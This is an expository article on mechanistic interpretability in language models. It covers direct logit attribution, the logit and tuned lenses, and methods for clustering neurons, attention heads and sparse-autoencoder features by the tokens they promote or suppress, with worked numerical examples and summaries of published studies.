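# Grouping language-model components by the tokens they promote or suppress

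## How a component's output is read as a list of tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

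To learn how a model reaches its prediction, researchers divide it into components and try to work out what each one does. With a ten-class image classifier, they could sort the components by the class whose score each one raises. A language model has a vocabulary instead of a short list of classes, so researchers often describe a component by the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers, and group components with similar token effects. This kind of description has no settled name, but "surrogate label" is a fair one because it does the job of a class label. Different methods of computing it can give different token lists for the same component.

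### The prediction as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as an embedding of the token at that position. Every layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the updates. Each update splits further, because a layer's output is itself a sum over its attention heads and its neurons, plus some constant bias terms. With c_i for the output of one such part, the final vector is

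x = h_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

In GPT-2 small the vector is 768 numbers long, and each of the 12 layers has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, so the sum runs over 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. To get from x to logits, the model rescales x in a step called the final normalisation (LayerNorm in GPT-2, the simpler RMSNorm in many later models) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

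logits = W_U · Norm(x)

A component is anything whose output researchers can isolate as a term in this sum. They mostly study neurons, attention heads and the features of sparse autoencoders.

Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward part (the MLP) has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. The model takes the dot product of w_in with the normalised residual stream, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function (GeLU in GPT-2) to get the activation a. The neuron's contribution is a · w_out. The activation varies with the prompt and position, while w_out consists of fixed weights.

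An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes attention weights A_s that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones, and it contributes W_O Σ_s A_s W_V r_s. Here r_s is the normalised residual vector at position s, and W_V and W_O are the head's matrices. A head has no single output direction because its output depends on the content of the positions it attends to.

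A sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature comes from a network, separate from the model, that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations at some layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature with a fixed direction d and an activation f that varies with the input, and it contributes f · d to the sum. The sum only approximates the original activations, so there is always an error term that belongs to no feature.

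### From a vector to token effects

If we ignore the final normalisation, the logits W_U x equal W_U h_0 + W_U c_1 + … + W_U c_n, because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. Each component therefore adds its own share to the logits. For a neuron, this share is W_U (a · w_out), or equivalently a · (W_U w_out). The vector W_U w_out has one number per vocabulary token and depends only on the model's weights, so it can be computed without running the model on any text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses this vector to approximate a neuron's effect on the prediction. Sorting the vector's entries gives two lists: the tokens that the neuron raises most when its activation is positive, and those that it lowers most.

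Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so only differences between tokens' logits matter. Gurnee and colleagues therefore centre W_U by subtracting its average across the vocabulary. Without this step, a neuron that raised every token's logit by the same amount would seem to promote the whole vocabulary, even though it changed no probabilities.

The final LayerNorm subtracts the mean of x's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain and bias. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division has to stay because σ depends on the whole of x, and therefore on all components together. Strictly speaking, then, no component has a share of the logits that is independent of the other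 components.

Direct logit attribution gets round this by freezing one number. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, records the value of σ at the final normalisation for the position of interest, and divides the component's output by that recorded value:

DLA(c) = W_U · c / σ(x)

W_U here already includes the gain and the mean subtraction. The method freezes σ only at this last normalisation. It does not need to freeze the normalisations inside earlier layers, because it takes the component's output as it was on that prompt and ignores its effect on later layers. With σ fixed, the shares of all components, the embedding and the biases add up exactly to the model's logits.

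Freezing σ leaves out the component's own influence on it. To get the exact direct effect, Baroni and colleagues subtract the component's output from the final residual stream, let LayerNorm recompute σ, and take the difference in logits. The two quantities agree only when removing the component barely changes σ. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was about half the size of the direct effect.

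A static label is computed from the weights alone and describes what one unit of positive activation would do. A per-prompt label describes what the component contributed at one position in one text, and is computed by multiplying the static readout by the activation and dividing by σ. For a neuron, multiplying by a/σ keeps the tokens in the same order when the activation is positive and reverses the order when it is negative, so a negative activation pushes down the tokens at the top of the static list.

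Negative activations occur in GPT-2 because GeLU dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs before returning towards zero. Although these values are small, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with negative activations were sometimes among the ten largest contributors in a GPT-2 layer. Most SAE designs rule out negative activations, so the promoted and suppressed tokens in a feature's static list don't swap. Static labels are less reliable for attention heads, because the vector a head adds can point in a different direction on every prompt. Labelling a head from its weights alone requires choosing an input token first.

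All of these readouts describe a component's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. The total effect is the change in the output when someone alters or removes the component and every later layer responds.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of four tokens: "Monday", "Tuesday", "cat" and "dog". Their rows in W_U are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first coordinate separates days from animals, the second separates the members of each pair, and the rows already average to zero. The final normalisation is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. (LayerNorm would be degenerate here, since subtracting the mean in two dimensions leaves only one.)

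A neuron in the last layer has w_out = (1, 0.5). Its static readout for "Monday" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the other three tokens' readouts are computed the same way. On some prompt its activation is 4, so it adds (4, 2). The rest of the model adds (3, −1), so the final vector is (7, 1), with a scale of √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. Direct logit attribution divides (4, 2) by 5 and multiplies by W_U, which gives 2.0 for "Monday".

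Comparing the logits with and without the neuron gives its exact direct effect. Without the neuron, the remaining vector (3, −1) has a scale of √5, about 2.24, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number than before. The logits are then about 2.24 for "Monday" and 3.13 for "Tuesday", compared with 3.0 and 2.6 with the neuron.

| Token | Static readout | Direct logit attribution, activation 4 | Exact direct effect, activation 4 | Direct logit attribution, activation −0.1 |
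|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.76 | −0.11 |
| Tuesday | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.53 | −0.07 |
| cat | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| dog | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.76 | 0.11 |

On this prompt, the neuron changes the choice between "Monday" and "Tuesday", raising the probability of "Monday" from about 29% to about 60%. Its exact direct effect lowers "Tuesday" and slightly raises "cat". From the static readout, one would instead label it a neuron for day names, with some preference for "Monday", and direct logit attribution ranks the tokens in the same order. These methods differ from the exact effect because the rest of the model already favours days over animals, and the normalisation fixes the length of the vector, so pushing further in that direction has almost no effect.

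The toy case exaggerates the problem because the neuron's output is more than half as long as the whole final vector, whereas a typical neuron in GPT-2 contributes a tiny fraction of it. But the same mechanism makes direct logit attribution inexact in real models. The last column shows that a negative activation reverses the neuron's effect. At −0.1, the "day names" neuron slightly promotes "dog" and "cat".

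### Where the idea of promoted concepts comes from

The practice of naming neurons by their top tokens draws heavily on work by Geva and colleagues. They proposed that feed-forward layers build a prediction by promoting concepts in the vocabulary space, meaning that each neuron's output vector promotes a set of tokens that a person can recognise as related. They call w_out a value vector, its dot product with a token's embedding a static score, and the neuron's activation a dynamic coefficient.

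A test of the proposal used ten value vectors sampled from every layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each vector and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. The students assigned 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

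These numbers support the idea, but not conclusively. Value vectors are clearly more coherent than noise, but annotators found patterns in noise too, and nearly two thirds of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern they could name. Geva and colleagues think the true share of tokens that fit a pattern is higher, because annotators see tokens out of context, many tokens are word fragments, and some patterns take specialist knowledge to spot. That seems plausible to us from reading token lists, but the experiment cannot show whether it is true.

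The output of a whole feed-forward layer, which is a sum of thousands of value vectors, is less readable than a single value vector. When the annotators read whole-layer outputs instead and excluded patterns made up of stopwords and punctuation, the share in GPT-2 dropped from 36.7% to 11.8%.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether layers promote the winning token or suppress its rivals. They examined the ten largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the model's eventual answer moved into first place and stayed there, these contributions gave it a mean score of 1.3 and an average maximum of 8.5. When a leading token lost first place, its mean score was 0.1. They concluded that tokens mostly lose the lead because the layers promote other tokens above them. Gurnee and colleagues later qualified this, finding that the late layers also contain neurons that suppress tokens.

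The most useful evidence for the labels comes from an intervention by Geva and colleagues, who picked ten value vectors by hand because their top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten vectors that had merely passed an automatic toxicity filter reduced it only to 52.7%, so the token lists did predict something about the model's behaviour. The intervention with the hand-picked vectors also raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 21.7 to 25.3. An activation of 3 is high for these neurons, so we cannot infer from this result what they do at their ordinary levels.

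A separate check compared the top 30 tokens from GPT-2 value vectors projected with and without LayerNorm. The two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, against roughly zero for random vectors, so the gain and mean subtraction preserve most of the label. The check does not measure the error from freezing σ, which depends on the rest of the residual stream.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The readouts so far start from one component. The logit lens starts from the whole residual stream partway through the model and applies the final normalisation and W_U to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

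LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

In the worked example, applying the logit lens just before the neuron's contribution means reading (3, −1), and the top token is "Tuesday". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the distributions decoded from successive GPT-2 layers converge fairly steadily on the final answer.

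The lens works much less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that on one passage it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, before layer 21. For two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens is also biased. Averaged over a dataset, it gives some tokens far more probability than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

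Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between layers. Skipping the remaining layers sets their updates to zero, but those updates may have a large average value that the model relies on. A few dimensions of the residual stream have very high variance, and they are unevenly spread across the layers. Even without those dimensions, the covariance of the coordinates changes gradually with depth. The Tuned Lens software documentation says that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next.

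The tuned lens inserts a correction for each layer, an affine map with a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ and keeps the language model fixed. It minimises the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong, because training on the actual next token would reward the map for learning facts about text that the model has not learned. The offset b_ℓ can account for the average update of the skipped layers, and the matrix A_ℓ can correct the drift.

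The repair reduced bias to well below that of the logit lens, and the decoded predictions had lower perplexity across the models tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually also worked on nearby layers, with a modest loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariance patterns diverged (a rank correlation of −0.78 in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia), which fits the drift explanation.

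Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, which lower perplexity does not show. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. In a second test, on a smaller Pythia, they swapped in values from other inputs and compared the directions in which the lens's output and the model's output moved. The agreement was better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

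### Reading one component through a trained map

These tests concern whole hidden states, so reading a single component takes some adjustment. Since A_ℓ is linear, the corrected state A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ is the sum of the offset b_ℓ and one term A_ℓ c for each component output c present at that layer. The offset must be left out because it belongs to no single component and would add the same tokens to every label. The scale again has to come from the whole corrected state. The component's reading is then W_U A_ℓ c divided by that scale. For a neuron, the static version is W_U A_ℓ w_out instead of W_U w_out.

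In the four-token example, an early neuron with w_out = (0, 1) has a static readout of +1 for "Monday" and "cat" and −1 for "Tuesday" and "dog", which makes no sense as a category. Suppose later layers regularly turn whatever is in the second coordinate at that depth into a contribution to the first. A trained map could then learn to swap the coordinates, and the readout would then be +2 for both days and −2 for both animals. The new label describes the neuron's effect after later processing, which the direct path alone would miss.

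The map can also mislabel a component because of how it is trained. Training minimises the map's average error over many texts, with whole hidden states as input. Suppose one neuron responds to diary entries but no later layer uses it, while a second neuron, active in the same texts, causes the model to predict day names. Because the two activations are correlated, the map can predict the final output about equally well whether it credits either neuron or splits the credit between them. The unused neuron may then receive the label "day names" even though removing it would change nothing. Using the model's own output as the training target does not prevent this, since the correlation exists inside the model.

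Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that trained probes can pick up spurious features, and their removal test is a reasonable answer to this concern for the lens as a whole. But the test covered the directions on which the lens depends most, and an arbitrary neuron's output vector may not be among them. Checking the lens's reading of a single component requires ablating the component (removing its output or replacing it with a neutral value) and seeing whether the probabilities of the named tokens change. The plain readout W_U w_out involves no training, so it can't pick up spurious correlations, but in early layers it may describe a direct path that has little effect.

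### Attributing probabilities instead of logits

All the additive methods above work on logits, but the same change in a logit can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 to a token's logit raises a probability of 50% to about 73% but barely changes one of 99%. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) tries to attribute the probability itself. The method follows a path from a baseline vector through the hidden states of selected layers to the final state, and integrates the change in the target token's probability along each segment. Each layer gets the credit for the segment that ends there. The intermediate values cancel, so the credits add up exactly to the final probability minus the baseline probability.

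A small Llama model's tokenizer splits "Hanoi", the answer to a question about the capital of Vietnam, into "H" and "anoi", and the last layer received 0.59 of the probability of "anoi". The method credits whole layers rather than neurons or heads, so it cannot label those components in its present form. Each credit is the difference between two logit-lens probabilities, so the logit lens's known misreadings in early layers carry over. Nguyen states that the method ignores what a layer contributes through later layers. An ablation test of whether the credited layers matter was planned but not yet run when the paper appeared.

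## How token effects are turned into groups

Several studies have tried to sort the parts of an ordinary classifier by output class. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split each ten-class image classifier into ten modules. Each module is a smaller network that separates one class from the other nine. To build the module for the digit 0, they run training images of 0 through the network and delete the connections of neurons that stay inactive. The remaining network outputs 0 for almost any image, so they run images of the other digits and restore the connections that matter most for those. Finally, they merge the nine other outputs into a single "not 0" output.

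The experiments used 16 small networks trained on images of digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothing. With all ten modules running side by side, accuracy was on average only 0.01 percentage points below that of the original network. But the modules shared many weights. The Jaccard index between two modules (0 for no overlap, 1 for identical weights) averaged between 0.40 and 0.75, depending on the network. One variant of the method reduced the overlap to 0.14 or less in 14 of the 16 networks, but in those 14 the recombined modules classified at most about 23% of images correctly. So even with ten classes, being able to label each module with a class doesn't mean that the weights divide neatly among the classes.

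*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) later extended the idea to convolutional networks, building one yes-or-no module per class. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) reports that the module for class 0 scored 98.5% on a balanced test of its own class and about 45% on each of the others, where guessing would give 50%. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue that test accuracy is too weak a check, because two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on inputs near the boundary between two classes. They require the split model to agree with the original near those boundaries and limit how much the components may overlap. Transformers trained on language classification tasks largely met this standard, while vision models often failed it.

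Next-token prediction is also a classification task, with each token as a class, but these classes are much less useful for grouping components. GPT-2 small has fewer neurons than tokens in its vocabulary, so each token cannot have its own neuron, let alone its own module. Pan and Rajan's method also needs a set of example inputs for each class. For the token "the", these would be all the texts in which "the" comes next, which have little else in common. Some rare tokens would have almost no examples. Many tokens are also not usefully separate categories. For example, "Monday" with and without a leading space are two different tokens. Researchers therefore compare components by their effects on the whole vocabulary, group them, and then name the groups.

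### The steps

1. Compute a vector of token effects for each component, either from the weights or from its contributions on a sample of texts.
2. Centre each vector by subtracting its average over the vocabulary.
3. Choose a measure of similarity between two vectors.
4. Form groups with a clustering algorithm, or assign components to groups by fixed rules.
5. Do the same with random directions, to see how much structure appears by chance.
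6. Ablate each group and check whether the tokens in its label respond.

Errors in the first step carry over to all the others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the mismatch between intermediate layers and the output vocabulary as the main limitation of such readouts. This mismatch can cause the readout to misrepresent two early-layer neurons in the same way, which puts them in the same group.

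Including or omitting the learned gain of the final normalisation also changes the similarities between components. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports raw gain weights from about −1.1 to 81.5 in a Gemma-2 model. Gemma-2 multiplies each coordinate by one plus this weight, so the multipliers run from about −0.1 to 82.5. If a researcher leaves the gain out, coordinates that the model amplifies many times over count the same as coordinates that it nearly removes.

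Representing each component with a single vector is a simplification. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that removing an SAE feature rarely changes the logits in the same direction across contexts.

### Why centring comes first

Suppose two components have effects on four tokens of (5, 5, 6, 6) and (−5, −5, −4, −4). The first seems to promote all four tokens and the second to suppress them, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is about −0.98, close to the minimum of −1. But the second vector is the first with 10 subtracted from every entry, so subtracting each vector's average turns both into (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of 1.

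The centred comparison is the right one, because the two components change the model's probabilities in exactly the same way. If a component adds e_i to the logit of token i, the token's probability goes from p_i to

p_i′ = p_i · exp(e_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(e_j)

Adding a constant k to every effect multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(k), which cancels. If the four tokens start at 25% each, either component lowers the first two to about 13% and raises the last two to about 37%.

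Under this formula, a token gains probability only if its effect e_i is greater than log Σ_j p_j exp(e_j), a threshold that depends on what the model was already predicting. A positive e_i is not enough, though it is commonly treated as if it were. Geva and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron as multiplying each token's probability by exp(e_i), up to a shared normalising term, and conclude that a positive e_i raises the probability. But with effects of (5, 5, 6, 6), the first two tokens lose probability despite their positive effects. Centring removes the meaningless constant, but the sign of a centred effect is still only a rough guide to whether a token gains or loses probability on a particular prompt.

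A constant shift across all logits can make unrelated components look alike. Suppose two neurons have uncorrelated effects on a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each also shifts every logit by one standard deviation of its own effects. If the shifts have the same sign, the uncentred cosine similarity between the neurons is 0.5. A clustering algorithm could then group them because of a shift that doesn't change any prediction.

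### Choosing a similarity measure

Cosine similarity compares the whole pattern of effects and ignores its overall strength. It treats a neuron that promotes day names and one that suppresses them as opposites. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would put them in the same group, which makes sense for sorting components by which tokens they affect, but not by whether they promote or suppress those tokens.

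Top-k overlap compares only the tokens that each component promotes most. With k = 30, it is the number of tokens shared by two components' top-30 lists, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists. This is close to how a person reads token lists. Two random lists of 30 from GPT-2's vocabulary would share about 0.02 tokens on average, so even a small overlap can look impressive. Random lists are too lenient a baseline, however, for reasons given below. The measure also ignores all tokens below the cutoff. If a neuron raises thousands of tokens a little, the order of its top 30 may be close to arbitrary.

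The third option is to describe the shape of the distribution of effects with statistics such as variance, skew and kurtosis, as Gurnee and colleagues do for GPT-2's neurons. These statistics do not depend on which tokens are involved, so they group components by type of effect rather than by topic. For example, a neuron for colours and a neuron for day names can have distributions with the same shape.

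### Comparing components without the full token lists

Storing the token effects of all GPT-2 small's neurons takes about 1.85 billion numbers. For cosine similarity this is unnecessary. Let a and b be the output vectors of two neurons, and let W_U be the unembedding matrix after centring, with the gain included. Their token effects are W_U a and W_U b, and the dot product of these is

(W_U a)^T (W_U b) = a^T (W_U^T W_U) b = a^T G b

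The matrix G = W_U^T W_U is called a Gram matrix. For GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and 768 columns, and it needs computing only once. The cosine similarity of the token effects is then

cos = a^T G b / √(a^T G a · b^T G b)

The four-token model from the previous section shows how this differs from comparing the output vectors directly. Its unembedding rows are (2, 1) for "Monday", (2, −1) for "Tuesday", (−2, 1) for "cat" and (−2, −1) for "dog", so G has 16 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose two neurons have output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vectors are perpendicular, so their plain cosine is 0. But a^T G b is 16 − 4 = 12, and each neuron's effects have a squared length of 20, so the cosine of their token effects is 0.6. The effects on the four tokens, in the order above, are (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1). Both neurons promote the days and suppress the animals, but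 the first promotes "Monday" more and the second promotes "Tuesday" more.

The same shortcut works for clustering. One can factor G as R^T R, where R is also a 768 × 768 matrix, and replace each output vector a with R a, which has about 65 times fewer entries than the full token-effect vector. Distances between these short vectors equal the distances between the full ones, and averaging the short vectors corresponds to averaging the full ones. K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster average, therefore gives the same groups from the same starting point. Top-k overlap and the shape statistics have no such general shortcut, because ranking tokens requires a value for each one.

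### Rare tokens and spelling variants

An unweighted cosine counts every token equally, although the model gives most of the vocabulary almost no probability at any position. Two neurons may therefore count as similar because they agree on tens of thousands of tokens that rarely matter, while disagreeing about common words. For a small effect, the change in a token's probability is approximately

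p_i · (e_i − Σ_j p_j e_j)

If a token's probability is negligible, it hardly changes, and the relevant average is weighted by the model's probabilities. This suggests weighting each token by its frequency in text, both when centring and when taking the dot product. The Gram shortcut still applies if each row of W_U is weighted before summing. Frequency weights introduce their own bias, because punctuation and words like "the" can dominate the comparison, and a neuron for chemical names may appear to do nothing. No weighting is neutral, so a group that appears under both equal weights and frequency weights deserves more trust than one that appears under only one of them.

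Spelling variants can make similar neurons look unrelated when their token lists are compared. If one neuron's top tokens are capitalised day names and another's are the lower-case versions, their top-k overlap can be zero. A researcher can merge variants that differ only in case or leading spaces by averaging their effects, but this hides neurons that only affect capitalisation or word boundaries.

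Another method merges words by meaning. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) applies k-means to the embeddings of a concept vocabulary for a model of images and text, which gives 120 clusters of synonyms and related words, with a median size of 110.5. The 25 most active concepts for an image class fell into a median of 16 clusters. Counting the clusters among a component's top 30 tokens would show whether they are 30 different words or variants of a few.

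### How many groups?

In k-means, the user must set the number of clusters, K, in advance. The image-text study used the silhouette score to choose K. This score compares each item's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A high score means tight, well-separated clusters, but some K always scores best, even if the data have no real clusters.

Other studies choose K to make the clusters easy to read. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), which clusters a language model's representations of words in context, uses 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid having any with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. This is a sensible choice for human annotators, but it doesn't show that the model has 1,000 concepts.

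The result can also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the k-means families of emotion vectors changed with the random seed, while the nearest neighbours of each emotion were robust, so the paper presents the neighbours first and the families as a less firm grouping. The same order seems advisable for token effects, because whether two neurons have nearly the same effects depends on their two vectors, while the family a neuron is assigned to also depends on K, the seed and all the other neurons.

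### Random directions and ablation

K-means returns K clusters even when the data is pure noise, so finding clusters is not in itself evidence of structure. The clusters have to be compared with those obtained from random directions in the residual stream, passed through the same unembedding matrix, rather than from random lists of tokens. In GPT-2 small, all token-effect vectors lie in a space of at most 768 dimensions, and any direction has similar effects on tokens with similar unembedding rows, so even a random direction can have related tokens at the top of its list.

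The random vectors in the annotation study by Geva and colleagues are a baseline of this kind. Annotators assigned 24.9% of the top tokens of GPT-2's neurons to patterns of meaning, against 4% for the random vectors, which is a wider relative gap than when all patterns are counted. For clustering, a stricter baseline would match the correlations between coordinates as well as their mean and spread. Otherwise, real neurons might look more clustered than noise just because many of them write to the same few dominant directions.

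Ablation then tests whether a group has the effect its label describes. Removing a group labeled "day names" should lower the logits of day names in texts where the group is active, and should do so more than removing the same number of other components with outputs of similar size. The logits of other tokens should change less. Ablating the whole group at once matters because its members may be redundant, in which case removing any one of them would have little effect.

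### Components that do the same thing and components that work together

Components can also be grouped for reasons other than similar token effects. The clearest example is a study of dates in GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at its predictions for the next two digits, which should be above 32. Across 10,000 sentences of this form, the total probability of later years exceeded that of the remaining years by 81.7 percentage points on average.

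To find the components responsible, they used path patching. They recomputed one component's output for the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, and sent this altered output only along the chosen path, here the direct path to the logits. Later layers still received the original output, so any change in the prediction came from the component's direct effect. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) contributed most, together with one attention head. Patching the direct path from MLP 10 lowered performance by 56%, while patching its paths through later layers lowered it by 16%, so MLP 10 is a good place to study direct token effects.

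Most of the layer's 3,072 neurons could be patched with almost no change in the result. For the important neurons, Hanna and colleagues multiplied each neuron's static readout by its activation for every start year. The third most important neuron had no effect for start years from about 10 to 50 and a distinct pattern for other start years. The fourth always promoted later years. The tenth suppressed all end years when the start year was in roughly the last ten of the century.

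No single neuron could compute greater-than, because a neuron's activation only scales its fixed list of token effects (or reverses it, if negative), while the correct cutoff moves with the start year. The summed effects of the ten most important neurons gave an imperfect version of greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one, with a consistent step up between the start year and the next.

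An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the possible end years are 20, 40, 60 and 80. Neuron A has effects (−3, −1, 1, 3), which favour late years, and neuron B has effects (−1, 1, 1, −1), which favour the middle years. The cosine similarity between their effects is 0.

| Start year | Activation of A | Activation of B | Summed effect on 20, 40, 60, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 2 | −5, 1, 3, 1 |
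| 50 | 2 | 0 | −6, −2, 2, 6 |

In both rows, the sum promotes exactly the valid end years. Neuron A alone would always put the cutoff at 50, and neuron B alone would never promote 80. Clustering by cosine similarity would separate these two neurons, although they perform the task only together. It would also group A with another neuron that promotes late years, even if that neuron is active in unrelated texts.

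So similarity of token effects finds components that can substitute for or reinforce one another. To find complementary components, researchers have to start from a task and look for the components that contribute to it, as Hanna and colleagues did. Their group's label, "greater-than", describes the components' combined effect rather than what each one does. The label also has limits. Given a sentence in which an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for the year's last two digits, the model used the same components and again predicted later years, which is wrong because an event can't start after it ends.

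The sums in this study are valid only if token effects are additive, and the final LayerNorm could have made the sums misleading. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with path patching, which compares two sets of actual logits, each computed with its own normalisation. The patterns for the top three neurons were essentially the same, and only the magnitudes differed. Patching the top ten neurons together also gave the same result as adding up ten separate patches, so summing individual readouts was sound for at least this group.

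The attention heads in the same circuit show a different limit. For a start year of 1732, the token they promote most in the whole vocabulary is "32", a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as the heads passing the start year on to the MLPs. A group labelled "promotes the start year" would describe the heads' token effects correctly but leave out how later layers use them.

### Grouping by activation

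Researchers can also ignore outputs and group neurons by when they are active. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed recent example. It groups neurons and input texts at the same time. Each module consists of a set of neurons U_k and the set of texts S_k on which those neurons are strongly active. The data are a table A with one row per neuron and one column per text. Each entry is the average size of the neuron's activation over the tokens of the text, after standardising each neuron so that those with typically large activations don't dominate.

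The method looks for the division into K modules, F, that maximises ξ(F) · B(F). The first factor, ξ, is the average of the table entries whose neuron and text are in the same module. On its own it would favour one huge module and many tiny ones. The second factor prevents this by rewarding balanced sizes:

B(F) = K / Σ_k 1/(|U_k| · |S_k|)

This is a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if even one module is very small. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module that most improves the product, does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text moves.

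Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with K set to 5, 10, 15 and 20. They compared it with five standard methods: k-means, a faster variant of k-means, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering and spectral co-clustering. It scored highest on the product in every case. For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, it scored 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best alternative. This comparison is only weak evidence of the modules' quality, since only the new method was designed to maximise that product.

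Their second test is more informative. They described each text by how strongly it activated each module, then trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from those K numbers. The new modules again scored highest in every comparison, but by margins of 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With 15 modules in the largest model, for example, logistic regression reached 82.4%, compared with 79.1% for k-means. The modules clearly carry information about topic, but ordinary clustering captures most of that information.

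The names of the modules, such as "Algorithmic Programming", come from language-model summaries of the texts that activate them. When the number of modules increases from ten to 20, the single writing module splits into creative, formal and professional writing. The modules are "decoupled" because the method requires every neuron to belong to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues adopt this requirement as a simplification, so it is not evidence that the model has no shared neurons.

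An activation label describes when a neuron is active, while a token label describes which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Two neurons may both be active in program code while one promotes closing brackets and the other suppresses English words. They would share a module here despite having no token effects in common. Conversely, neurons in a cooking module and a chemistry module might both promote units of weight. Neither of the two tests measures which tokens a module promotes, so those tokens can't be inferred from the module's name.

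### Clusters and rules in published work

Several studies use both a clustering algorithm and token effects but don't cluster the token effects themselves. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) look for neurons in GPT-2 large that are responsible for a concept such as hate speech. They average the model's final-layer representations of 2,000 hateful sentences into one vector, feed it back into the model and record each neuron's activation. K-means then groups the neurons by this single number. After clustering, they rank each cluster by how much switching off its neurons one at a time changes the log-probabilities of chosen hate-related words, and then switch off the whole top cluster.

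The procedure includes a group ablation, which many labelling studies lack, but it in effect clusters neurons by how strongly they activate. Neurons with opposite token effects therefore fall into the same cluster if they are equally active. The ranking does not separate them either, because it uses the absolute size of the change.

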